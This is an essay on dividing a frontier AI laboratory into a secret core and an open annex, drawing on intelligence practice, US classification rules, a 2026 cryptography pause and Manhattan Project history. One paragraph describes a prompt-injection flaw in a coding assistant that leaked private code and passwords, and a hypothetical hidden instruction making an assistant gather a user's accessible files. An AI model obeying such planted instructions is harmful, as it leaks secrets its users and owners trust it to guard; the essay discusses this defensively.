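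Intelligence agencies have the same problem. The journalist Erik German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, as saying that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant can draw on all of an agency's secrets. Raymond's company sells part of a solution, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same worry among security staff at leading AI companies. However, an assistant with too little information is not much use.

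The cleared core could still use AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth level bans coding assistants that send material to an outside company, but a frontier laboratory could run its own model on its own machines. The laboratory would have to decide what data that model may learn from and search.

The laboratory could train a separate model for each compartment. This gives the strongest protection, because a model can't reveal files it was never trained on. But ten compartments would need ten models, and the laboratory would have to retrain them all whenever it improved the underlying model. To use one model for all their work, people admitted to several compartments would need one trained on that combination, and ten compartments can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. The laboratory would train models only for the combinations it needed, and people with other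 combinations would have to switch between models that were each trained on only part of their material. Each model would also contain its compartment's secrets, so anyone who stole it or gained access to it could try to extract them.

A cheaper method is to use one model for everybody and check permissions when it looks something up. German gives the example of an analyst who covers Iraq. The system searches a library that holds only documents she may see, gives the relevant passages to the model, and often deletes the exchange when the session ends. If she asks about Chinese weapons, the search finds nothing. The model must never have been trained on secret documents, or its answers could reveal them to people without permission to see them.

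The company Ask Sage already offers secure search of this kind and had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 government agencies when German wrote in April 2026. But reports on Iraq and China are easier to keep apart than the parts of a training system. Several compartments may use the same piece of code, and one careless label could make a secret setting searchable by all of them. The laboratory would need people to label its files and keep permissions up to date as staff changed projects.

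Permission checks can also fail when an attacker deceives the assistant. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that let attackers extract code and passwords from other people's private projects by feeding the assistant malicious instructions. The assistant had legitimate access to those projects because their owners did. In a split laboratory, an instruction hidden in an outside document could similarly make an assistant gather everything its user is allowed to see.

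Logging every prompt and answer helps catch such attacks and careless mistakes. It needs no new models or labels, and could start within weeks. But it usually reveals a leak only after someone has read the answer. It also requires staff to review the logs. If 1,000 employees each send 50 prompts a day and software flags one in 200, reviewers have 250 exchanges to read a day. At five minutes each, that is about 21 hours of work, or three full-time jobs.

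Those reviewers would need to recognise secrets from every compartment. They would soon know more about the laboratory's work than almost anyone else, which would make them valuable targets for a foreign intelligence service. The laboratory could assign each reviewer to a single compartment, but a SUMMIT reviewer wouldn't recognise an ALPINE secret in an answer. A program could compare answers with every compartment's files, but it would then have the broad access that the assistant was supposed to lack.

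For most work, the best choice is probably one shared model that has never trained on any compartment's secrets, with permission checks on every search and logs for finding what the checks miss. A separate model makes sense where a compartment's material is especially sensitive and training on it would help the staff a great deal.

An assistant confined to one compartment could also reduce the work the barriers create. When Dr. Chen asks her question, an assistant that can read only ALPINE's files could draft the one-page summary in minutes. An ALPINE researcher would then only have to check it and remove anything too revealing before it left the compartment. The approvals would still take time.

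## Setting up an open annex and passing results across

Good researchers can usually work at a university or a company instead, so an annex has to offer them computing power, models worth studying and freedom to publish. Staff in the core also have to want some of the annex's results, or they will have little reason to share anything.

### Computing power and problems

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A small test with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would take three and a half days, so an annex with 1,000 such chips could run nearly 300 of these tests a day. It could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17 days. A run needing a thousand times as much computation, which is closer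 to frontier size, would take 47 years. The annex could find many promising ideas, but it would depend on the core to learn whether they work at scale.

Choosing problems for the annex is more delicate, because a list of the core's questions would also reveal its research plans. Suppose the core's newest model handles long documents badly. The core's managers could ask the annex for ways to reduce the memory that any model needs for long documents, without mentioning the fault. This would reveal little about the core's work, though the annex might solve a slightly different problem from the one the core has.

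Some useful problems depend more on access to data than on classified information. CSIS notes that the national laboratories hold decades of archived scientific data, much of it unstructured, and that their supercomputers produce simulation results that exist nowhere else. It recommends that the proposed American Science Cloud, a system for sharing such data with companies and universities, verify every member's identity and keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. An open annex could work with the data shared through this system.

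### Three levels of access to models

The cheapest option is for the annex to use only open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers can modify them and publish everything, but many of the best ones are Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), said that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research". A government annex might lose access sooner than a university would.

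A laboratory could also give the annex the weights of older core models, kept on a closed network. These would be more useful than an outsider's model of similar ability because they share much of their design and training data with the current core model. For the same reason, a thief could use them to learn about design choices that the core still uses. The laboratory could wait to share an old model until open-weight models matched its dangerous abilities, but it would also have to check what the old model's architecture reveals.

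With supervised use, annex staff send questions to the current core model and read its answers, or give core staff experiments to run. They never receive the weights, and the laboratory limits their requests so that distillation is harder.

| Access | What annex researchers can do | Main limitation | Main risk to the core | Who can repeat the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models only | Take models apart, retrain them, publish everything | Findings may not hold for the newest core model | Almost none | Anyone |
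| Older core models | The same experiments on a closed network, with some of the core's own records | The newest abilities are missing | Theft of design choices still in use | Other annex staff |
| Current core models without weights | Measure behaviour and propose experiments | Nobody in the annex can look inside the model | Copying, or dangerous answers | Core staff |

The best level of access depends on the research question. A study of how models store facts can probably start with an open-weight model. Measuring an ability that appeared only in the latest model requires supervised use, and other scientists will have to take the result partly on trust. Most projects could begin with open weights and move up only when a finding seems worth checking. This would also keep the queue for the core's staff short.

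### Directive 189

The main American policy on open science is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It does not cover proprietary research, industrial development or production. Its best-known line states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted".

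Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, points out that people pay much less attention to the second principle of NSDD-189. Under that principle, if national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the government controls it through classification, although other laws may also apply. Donovan, who used to handle research security at the White House, calls it incoherent to demand that information be both open and kept from China, and argues that officials should either classify a result or leave it unrestricted.

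An annex therefore needs someone nearby who can classify new information, a power held only by certain senior officials called original classification authorities. The National Science Foundation has none who can classify at the Secret or Top Secret level. Its staff can refer a worrying result to another agency, but Donovan has heard that such reviews almost never happen. The Energy Department has such officials, but an annex built on the Foundation's National AI Research Resource, as Hammond proposed, would need to borrow one.

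Export rules generally don't apply to fundamental research, but only if the researchers haven't accepted restrictions on publishing it for proprietary or security reasons. If the laboratory could veto any annex paper, the work might stop counting as fundamental research, and foreign staff might then need licences to do it. The rules make an allowance for review systems at federal agencies and federally funded research centres. This would probably cover the annex's own employees, but university partners couldn't rely on it, so their contracts should limit the review to checking whether a paper contains information that the core supplied.

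The directive is hard to apply to AI because the same experiment can be both science and product development. A study of why models forget old facts during training might lead directly to a better training recipe. Donovan says agencies have stretched "fundamental" over the years to include research with an obvious use. He also reports that, according to university officials, the Energy Department now seems to treat almost all basic research as risky. University administrators tend to choose the most cautious reading of unclear rules, so a vague boundary could close much of the annex even if nobody decided to close it.

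### Foreign nationals at national laboratories

Foreign staff face limits even on unclassified work at a national laboratory. The Energy Department requires approval before a foreign national gets access to a laboratory's sites, information or technology, and it checks people from a list of sensitive countries more closely. In 2025 it added South Korea to that list, though at the lowest level. It also bars laboratory employees from taking part in recruitment programmes run by the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

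Congress has gone further at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 bars citizens of the same four countries from non-public areas unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. Some senators want a similar ban at all 17 national laboratories. They cite figures showing that about 40,000 foreign citizens received access in fiscal year 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia.

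The annex's location therefore largely determines who can work there. An annex at Los Alamos would be very well guarded but would have almost no Chinese researchers. A civilian science laboratory or a university campus could admit more of them, at least under current law. Putting the core and the annex on separate sites would avoid this problem, but their staff would rarely meet.

Donovan doubts that exclusion protects ideas, because a rejected scientist still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere. His most dramatic example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who went on to build China's missile programme after the United States detained and deported him in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies. The case shows how badly exclusion can backfire, but not how often it does. It is also weaker evidence against declining to hire people who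 know no secrets, because Qian already knew some when he was expelled.

### Sending an annex idea to the core

None of the main proposals describes a boundary review, so the steps here, and most of the time limits, are one possible design. Suppose Dr. Lindgren, a Swedish researcher in the annex, has found a way to halve the memory that small models need for long documents, and wants to know whether it works on the core's best model.

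1. Lindgren submits his code, his results and a description of what would count as success.
2. Within two working days, staff put the material through the core's usual screening for incoming data.
3. Within ten working days, a core researcher decides whether the test is worth the computing time. A refusal needs a reason, even if it is only "too expensive".
4. Before the test, the core and Lindgren agree on what he will hear afterwards.
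5. Core staff run the test, and a reviewer checks that the reply contains only what they agreed.

The fourth step prevents a leak that is easy to overlook. If the core normally reports failures but refuses to discuss successes, Lindgren can tell from a refusal that his method worked. The core therefore has to choose the form of its answer before it knows the result. It could promise a full reply for an ordinary idea and, for a sensitive one, either no reply whatever the result or a one-word answer after six months.

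Lindgren should remain free to publish the method and his small-model results, since he produced both in the open. The core would keep the large-scale result and the settings that made it work. If managers wanted to stop his paper, they would have to ask an official to classify it, and a foreign author might then lose access to his own work. They should do this very rarely, because after one or two such cases annex researchers would probably stop sending the core their best ideas.

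### Releasing a core result

A core result needs more checks on its way out, because nobody can recall it after publication.

1. The author lists each claim in the paper and the compartment it came from.
2. A reviewer from that compartment compares the claims with a classification guide, a written list of what senior officials have already decided is secret. Routine cases take up to ten working days.
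3. A second reviewer compares the paper with earlier releases, looking for facts that reveal something in combination.
4. If the guide doesn't cover a claim, an original classification authority decides within 30 days. Executive Order 13526 sets the same limit when someone without this power refers information to an agency that has it.
5. The author receives approval, requested changes, a date for another look, or a refusal with written reasons.

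After a missed deadline, an annex paper should be released automatically, but a core paper should go to the laboratory's director, who would have to explain the delay.

Under the executive order, officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something should leave it unclassified. But reviewers have an incentive to withhold papers, because releasing a secret can end a career and holding back a harmless paper rarely gets anyone into trouble. The laboratory could offset this a little by publishing how long reviews take and how many papers it refuses.

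Staffing matters at least as much as the written deadline. Suppose requests arrive at random, 40 a week on average, and the office can handle 45. By a standard queueing formula, the average request takes 1/(45 − 40) of a week, or one working day. If requests rise 10 percent, to 44 a week, the average becomes a full week, five times as long. An office that looks slightly overstaffed is therefore probably about the right size.

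The government's ordinary process for appealing a classification is too slow for research in which a lead may last only months. An agency has 60 days to answer a formal challenge, and the challenger can go to an interagency panel after 120 days without an answer. Only people authorised to hold the information may use this process, which excludes uncleared annex researchers. The laboratory would need its own appeals process, perhaps with a panel that has ten working days to decide. A cleared scientist with no stake in the core's project could read the material that the annex researcher can't and argue the annex's side.

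### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

Suppose the core wants to hide the size of its newest model. Over a year, its staff publish four papers on other subjects. One mentions that the training cluster had 50,000 chips, and another that the run lasted 60 days. A third gives the chips' average speed as 400 trillion operations a second, and a fourth reports that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

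Anyone can multiply the first three numbers to get about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, then divide by six times the number of tokens to get 1.15 trillion parameters. If the model uses only some of its parameters at a time, this is the number used for each token. No single paper revealed the parameter count, and a different reviewer might have approved each of the four papers.

The second reviewer therefore needs a searchable record of everything the laboratory has released, including talks and job advertisements. A program could help by trying to deduce the listed secrets from that record and the new paper. Outsiders can do the same, and Donovan notes that AI can now combine scattered information faster than a team of graduate students.

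Making the four numbers vaguer helps to hide the model's size. If each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the model might have anywhere from about 0.2 trillion to 5.8 trillion parameters. But other scientists may need the exact figures to interpret the work, so it would usually be better to withhold one number entirely and publish the other three accurately. The reviewer has to choose which one to withhold before all four have been published.

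### An outside improvement to a closed model's proof

A result from a closed model went through a simpler version of this process in autumn 2026. It concerned two well-known problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers and about *n*³ steps for a network of *n* points. Researchers had failed for decades to reduce either exponent, and many treated both as lower limits when judging how hard other problems are.

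An internal Anthropic research model found an algorithm that beats both. In September, the company shared it under a confidentiality agreement with Josh Alman of Columbia and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, and gave them the public version of Claude to work with. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the change in exponent would save only about 1 percent of the steps, so the value is theoretical.

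The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but calculates only the entries that the problem needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different algebraic identities and failed. After receiving the model's version, they simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. Their paper includes faster methods for several related problems, such as measuring how much two branching structures differ.

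Publication brought in more people. Nine days later, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents. In this version, each entry is the sum of six products that other entries also use, minus one product of its own. Sharing saves work because a scheme with a size setting of 81 needs only six shared products for every 81 entries. Karingula and Lovett worked with ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and a large group of AI agents, so they didn't need Anthropic's internal model either.

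This is good evidence that open researchers can improve what a closed model produces without seeing its weights or learning how it was trained. The confidential stage is also worth copying, because it let two experts examine the result before everyone else saw it. But this was an easy case for a reviewer, because Anthropic wanted to publish, the proof had no obvious use to an attacker, and Claude had checked the main results in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. A discovery about how to train better models would be much harder to release, and outsiders would need a large cluster to test it. The case supports an annex for mathematics and theory more strongly than one for training methods.

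### When an open subject closes

Cryptographers normally publish attacks on each other's systems, and people come to trust the systems that survive. In 2026 AI models became good enough at finding such attacks to alarm the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and helps protect American systems. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies hadn't broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

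The NSA asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been holding back since October, Google's research nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI also paused. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. Such a team would amount to a compartment inside a private company.

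On 6 December, Reuters reported that the agency was weighing broader rules. People in the AI industry might need a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Commercial users would face limits on using AI to look for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

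The government is cautious for two main reasons. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Organisations also need time to replace vulnerable systems, and on 2 December the NSA called for an immediately faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

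In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography and reported them to the government. They were withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings, but argued that testing should continue because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

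Critics of the proposed rules make a similar argument more forcefully. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans couldn't, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that restrictions would leave American users more exposed. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the government proposed in 1993 that would have let officials read messages. An outside scientist, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it. Castro also cites a random-number standard that the NSA had secretly influenced and the government later withdrew.

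In those cases, officials wanted to be able to read the systems, whereas the NSA is now urging people to adopt stronger encryption. The cases still show why outside checks matter and why cryptographers may distrust an agency that asks to see every new attack first.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap holds in cryptography, secrecy could delay a Chinese discovery until about early 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower. Secrecy would therefore give defenders a useful head start, but it would probably end before most of them had finished. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack for a few months, but a much weaker reason to stop people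 from looking for attacks, because defenders need to know which systems to replace first.

Foreign researchers would bear much of the burden of a clearance rule. Reuters' other source said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. This would be legally easier in a government annex than in a company.

An annex contract should therefore state what happens if a research subject becomes classified. Under Directive 189, an official would have to make a formal classification decision. The laboratory could require that decision to name the subject narrowly and to expire after, say, 90 days unless the official renewed it. Foreign staff would keep their jobs and move to another project, and the laboratory would apply for limited access for anyone whose own work had become secret. Some cryptographers would still refuse to join on those terms,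 but they could decide that before spending a year on the research.

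## What the Manhattan Project and later secret laboratories show

Proposals for a national AI project often cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It used compartments on a far larger scale than any AI laboratory would. Scientists on the project left detailed complaints about the compartment rules, and several spies got past them.

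### General Groves's rules

According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, the civilian committee that ran the uranium research had required compartmentalization since 1940, before the Army took control of the project. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project from 1942, extended compartmentalization to almost all of its work.

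The Manhattan Project had two basic rules for sharing information: need-to-know, and a limit on how much even someone who needed to know could be told. Employees were to work in small teams that couldn't inspect or discuss one another's work. The Army also divided up the blueprints for its factories and told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers bought raw materials from several companies so that no seller could easily guess what they were for.

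Groves called compartments "the very heart of security". He also thought they made people more efficient by forcing them to "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. His claim about efficiency matters a great deal for an AI laboratory, because if it is true, compartments might improve security without slowing the work. But Groves was defending his own rules, and much of what his scientists reported is evidence against this claim.

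The rules for sharing information between sites were especially strict. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, whose Chicago laboratory worked on plutonium and the reactors that would make it, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, would design the bomb. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that would help the work at both. Read literally, this rule was stricter than need-to-know, because it barred Chicago from sending a measurement that only Los Alamos needed.

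The agreement specified who could exchange information and how. It excluded production reactors, military weapons and the timing of various developments. For the most sensitive or doubtful matters, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago. Even Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer was worried too.

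### Why Los Alamos was different

The government built Los Alamos partly because scattered research had gone badly. *Los Alamos Science* (1983), the laboratory's magazine, quotes an official history which says that early work on the bomb was "seriously hampered" because the researchers were not in one place. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials also feared universities were too likely to leak secrets. An isolated laboratory would let scientists work together and be easier to guard.

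Groves first wanted to make the scientists army officers. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains that he backed down after many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. Oppenheimer wanted free discussion inside the laboratory and accepted that this would require tight controls on contact with the outside.

Oppenheimer's rules of June 1943 were much looser than Groves's. Staff could see a document if it would help them work more effectively, or if knowing its contents would help them keep it secret. The second reason is sensible, because people can avoid discussing a secret more easily if they know what it is. Group leaders could give a person access to particular information, and division leaders could recommend a cleared person for general access. He didn't regulate conversation, though he urged everyone to think before speaking.

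The laboratory also held a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium for the bomb. According to the Department of Energy history, this information was vital to Los Alamos.

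The Nuclear Museum describes the scientists' openness as an exception that stayed "inside the fence". In return for this freedom, the staff accepted limits on their movement and privacy. A fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, and another surrounded the whole town. From December 1943, censors read personal mail. Until autumn 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies.

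Los Alamos was therefore almost one large compartment with a strong outer wall. This helped when the work changed direction. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, describes two ways to set off a bomb. The gun method fired one piece of nuclear material into another, while implosion used explosives to squeeze a ball of material from all sides.

For its first six months the laboratory concentrated on the gun design and kept implosion as a backup. Theorists then calculated that a very fast implosion would compress solid metal, which gave implosion important advantages. In October 1943 the governing board decided to push implosion harder. The laboratory had already expanded its implosion work when it gave up on a plutonium gun in August 1944.

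Work on implosion brought together theorists, explosives experts and metallurgists, who had to adjust their plans as they learned more. The official history doesn't credit the colloquium for the change, and a more divided laboratory might have managed it too. But under the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos, many of those adjustments would have needed a permitted topic, a named contact or a special exception.

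### What compartments cost

The most dramatic estimate of the delay caused by compartments comes from Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project. He told a congressional committee after the war that compartments had kept scientists from realising they could produce enough uranium-235, the explosive kind of uranium, to make bombs. He said that nobody put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment", and that the United States could otherwise have had the bomb eighteen months earlier.

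The Army's part of the project lasted about 38 months, from June 1942 to August 1945, so the eighteen months Szilard claimed could have been saved were nearly half of it. His explanation of the delay is plausible, but the figure is much harder to believe. The country still had to build huge factories to produce the uranium, and an earlier insight would have saved eighteen months only if that construction had also started and finished much sooner. Szilard also complained that important secrets leaked between compartments anyway. If they did, the barriers probably caused less delay than he said.

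Other scientists criticised the policy without giving a number. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse who left Los Alamos after a month, said working under the policy was like doing a very difficult job with three hands tied behind his back. James Franck, who worked in Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict about secrecy, but said the policy had wasted talent and "precious time". His criticism carries some weight because he accepted the case for the policy.

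Physicist Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes a more specific failure. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and Emilio Segrè, a colleague at Los Alamos, insisted on going there to help. The Army objected at first because it wanted to keep Los Alamos information in one place. When Segrè visited, he saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way, and they said they would.

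The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much purified material. But water slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting them. Feynman says that in water a hundredth as much uranium could start a deadly reaction. When he inspected the plant, he also found boxes of uranium close together on opposite sides of the same wall.

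A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman said that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were given the explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

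Feynman told this story about thirty years later and liked to entertain an audience, so he may have embellished some details. But the physics is sound, and the case shows a weakness in need-to-know that written requests can't fix. Dr. Chen, the invented researcher in RAND's example, knew what to ask the other compartment, while the workers at Oak Ridge didn't know there was anything to ask. Segrè found the danger because he understood bombs and happened to walk past the container.

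Feynman also describes a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines at Los Alamos. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose of the work. The soldiers became excited, worked at night and invented better methods. The group then finished nine problems in three months.

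That is nine times the earlier rate, but not all of the increase came from telling the soldiers what the work was for. Feynman had just replaced a manager who had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising the work. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Some of those improvements came from the soldiers themselves, so telling them the purpose probably helped a good deal, though nobody can separate its effect from those of the other changes.

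### What stayed secret and what got out

The Manhattan Project had nearly 129,000 workers at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, and dividing the work into compartments kept most of them from learning much that a spy could use. Most knew only about the work at their own site and generally didn't know exactly what their building made. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product.

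Investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage across the Manhattan Project. If everyone there had known how the bomb worked, any of the spies might have passed on the design. This is the best evidence that compartments were useful, though nobody knows how many of the spies could have obtained the design without compartments.

Security officers caught people passing information to the Soviet Union from university laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago. The laboratories dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into jobs where it could watch them. One man dismissed from Chicago had taken highly classified material with him, and officers later found it in his luggage in Canada.

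Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's officers listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos, the most heavily guarded site, without finding a single spy. They didn't know they had missed any. An internal history written in 1944 concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out, as Aftergood (2014) reported when the government released the history's missing page. An AI laboratory that has detected no thefts should be careful about concluding that there have been none.

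Historians now know of four wartime spies at Los Alamos. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) lists the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. All four worked for the Soviet Union, then an American ally, while project leaders had designed much of their security with Germany in mind.

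Tighter compartments would probably not have stopped Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee on the British team, from giving the Soviet Union detailed information about the design of the bomb. He worked in the theoretical division and needed much of that information for his job. Hans Bethe, who led the division, called him "one of the most valuable men in my division", according to the National Park Service, so keeping him away from the central problems would have slowed the work.

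Stricter rules might have kept Fuchs from learning about other groups' work. But controls on documents would have had limited effect, because he wrote out equations and data from memory when he had no copies, as the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* describes. Bethe later recalled that Fuchs knew as much as anyone, so he hardly needed to ask suspicious questions.

**Theodore Hall.** Compartments could have done more to limit what Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, passed on. He ran experiments for the implosion bomb and would have had to know about those. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall*, he also gave the Soviet Union several processes for purifying plutonium. These seem to have had little to do with his experiments, so Groves's stricter rules might have kept them from him. The Soviet Union would still have learned about implosion, and Hall's information was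 useful partly because it confirmed what Fuchs had supplied.

The colloquium was open to scientists but closed to technicians like David Greenglass, an army sergeant and machinist, so he probably learned little from it. But he had to see the parts he made, and he could describe them to someone else. Narrower compartments might have reduced the number of parts he saw or kept him from learning their purpose, but only better vetting or supervision was likely to stop him altogether.

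Vetting also involved a difficult trade-off. A ban on anyone with communist ties would have excluded Fuchs, who had been an active communist as a student in Germany. It would also have excluded Oppenheimer, who had never joined the Communist Party but had given money to its causes and had communist friends and relatives. In 1943 an army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

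Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for the government, made a broader argument for admitting people considered security risks. In 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton because he had signed political petitions, and Bush overruled it. In his reply, which is in Wellerstein's document collection, Bush argued that scientists who already understood the subject might be safer inside the project, sworn to secrecy and under observation. But observation did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing secrets to the Soviet Union while he worked on the project.

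Physical security was uneven as well. Patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about thirty unsecured documents a week. After the war, Feynman found that armed guards protected the library's vault, while a colleague kept a copy of every document in nine office filing cabinets. Feynman opened one by guessing that its combination was 27-18-28, from the first digits of the mathematical constant e, and the other eight had the same combination. RAND's warning about less secure copies of model weights also applies to paper documents.

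Historians disagree about how much the spies helped. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, John Earl Haynes says that Soviet scientists learned which approaches had failed, and so built a bomb in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Wellerstein is more cautious because the Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the information and repeated the work themselves. Producing the nuclear material was the largest part of the job, and they had to work out most of how to do it on their own.

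The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States used its own. Wellerstein explains that well-informed generals such as Groves wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build, and never expected it to keep the bomb from them forever. By that standard the compartments may have worked in part, even though the design leaked.

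### Laboratories with open and closed parts

The Manhattan Project had a cleared part but nothing like an open one. Some later institutions combined secret work with open research, each in a different way.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to develop air defences for the United States. Its main site is at an Air Force base in Lexington, about a dozen miles from the university. MIT manages the laboratory, whose staff do secret work, but keeps classified research off its campus, so students and foreign researchers can work there without clearances.

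Early computer technology moved in both directions between the MIT campus and Lincoln Laboratory. Engineers at MIT developed magnetic-core memory for a computer called Whirlwind, and Lincoln used it in a network of computers that tracked aircraft. Lincoln later built an experimental transistor computer, the TX-0. Once it had a more powerful successor, it lent the TX-0 to the campus in 1958, where students used it to write some of the first interactive programs. An AI laboratory's core could similarly give its annex an older model, but a model can be copied much faster than a computer like the TX-0 could.

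MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has lasted more than seventy years and produced technology that both the military and private companies use. Two of its engineers left in 1957 to found Digital Equipment Corporation, which became a leading computer maker. Lincoln's record is good evidence that a university can manage a closed laboratory without closing its campus. But the work was easier to divide because radar and computer hardware have parts that separate teams can build to an agreed specification.

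In 2011, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, two of the nuclear weapons laboratories, opened the Livermore Valley Open Campus on about 110 acres just outside the fence of their California sites. University and company researchers can work there without entering classified areas, though visitor rules for foreign citizens still apply. The campus includes Sandia's Combustion Research Facility, where visiting scientists had already been studying flames and engines for about thirty years.

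Livermore divides its computers in a similar way. Its El Capitan supercomputer does classified weapons calculations, and Tuolumne, a smaller machine of the same design, does unclassified research. Scientists can develop general software on the open machine and then use it on the classified one. An AI annex would do much the same when it tested an idea on a small model for the core. The facility's long history shows that outsiders want to work in such a place, but it does not show how much the weapons programme has gained from them.

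The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation, took a third approach, in which the same people can do both secret and open work. Since the late 1950s it has employed mathematicians to work on codes for the National Security Agency, first at Princeton and later also in La Jolla, California, and Bowie, Maryland. University mathematicians with clearances join them for summer projects. A mathematician who knows the agency's problems can therefore recognise a useful idea at an ordinary conference.

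Mathematics has also moved from secret laboratories into open research. In the 1960s Leonard Baum and his colleagues at the institute developed and published methods for finding hidden patterns in sequences, which other researchers later used to make computers recognise speech. James Simons, a mathematician who worked there in the same decade, said staff could spend half their time on their own research, and he published important work in geometry while he was there. This freedom did not extend to politics, and the institute dismissed him in 1968 after he publicly opposed the Vietnam War.

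This arrangement avoids one of the annex's main problems, because nobody has to guess what the secret side needs. But it doesn't help foreign researchers, since staff need clearances even if they spend half the week on open work. It suits mathematics particularly well, because a mathematician can publish a general theorem without mentioning the code that inspired it.

All three institutions show that one management can run both open and secret research for decades. None can be compared with an undivided laboratory doing the same work, so they can't show how much the division slowed the work.

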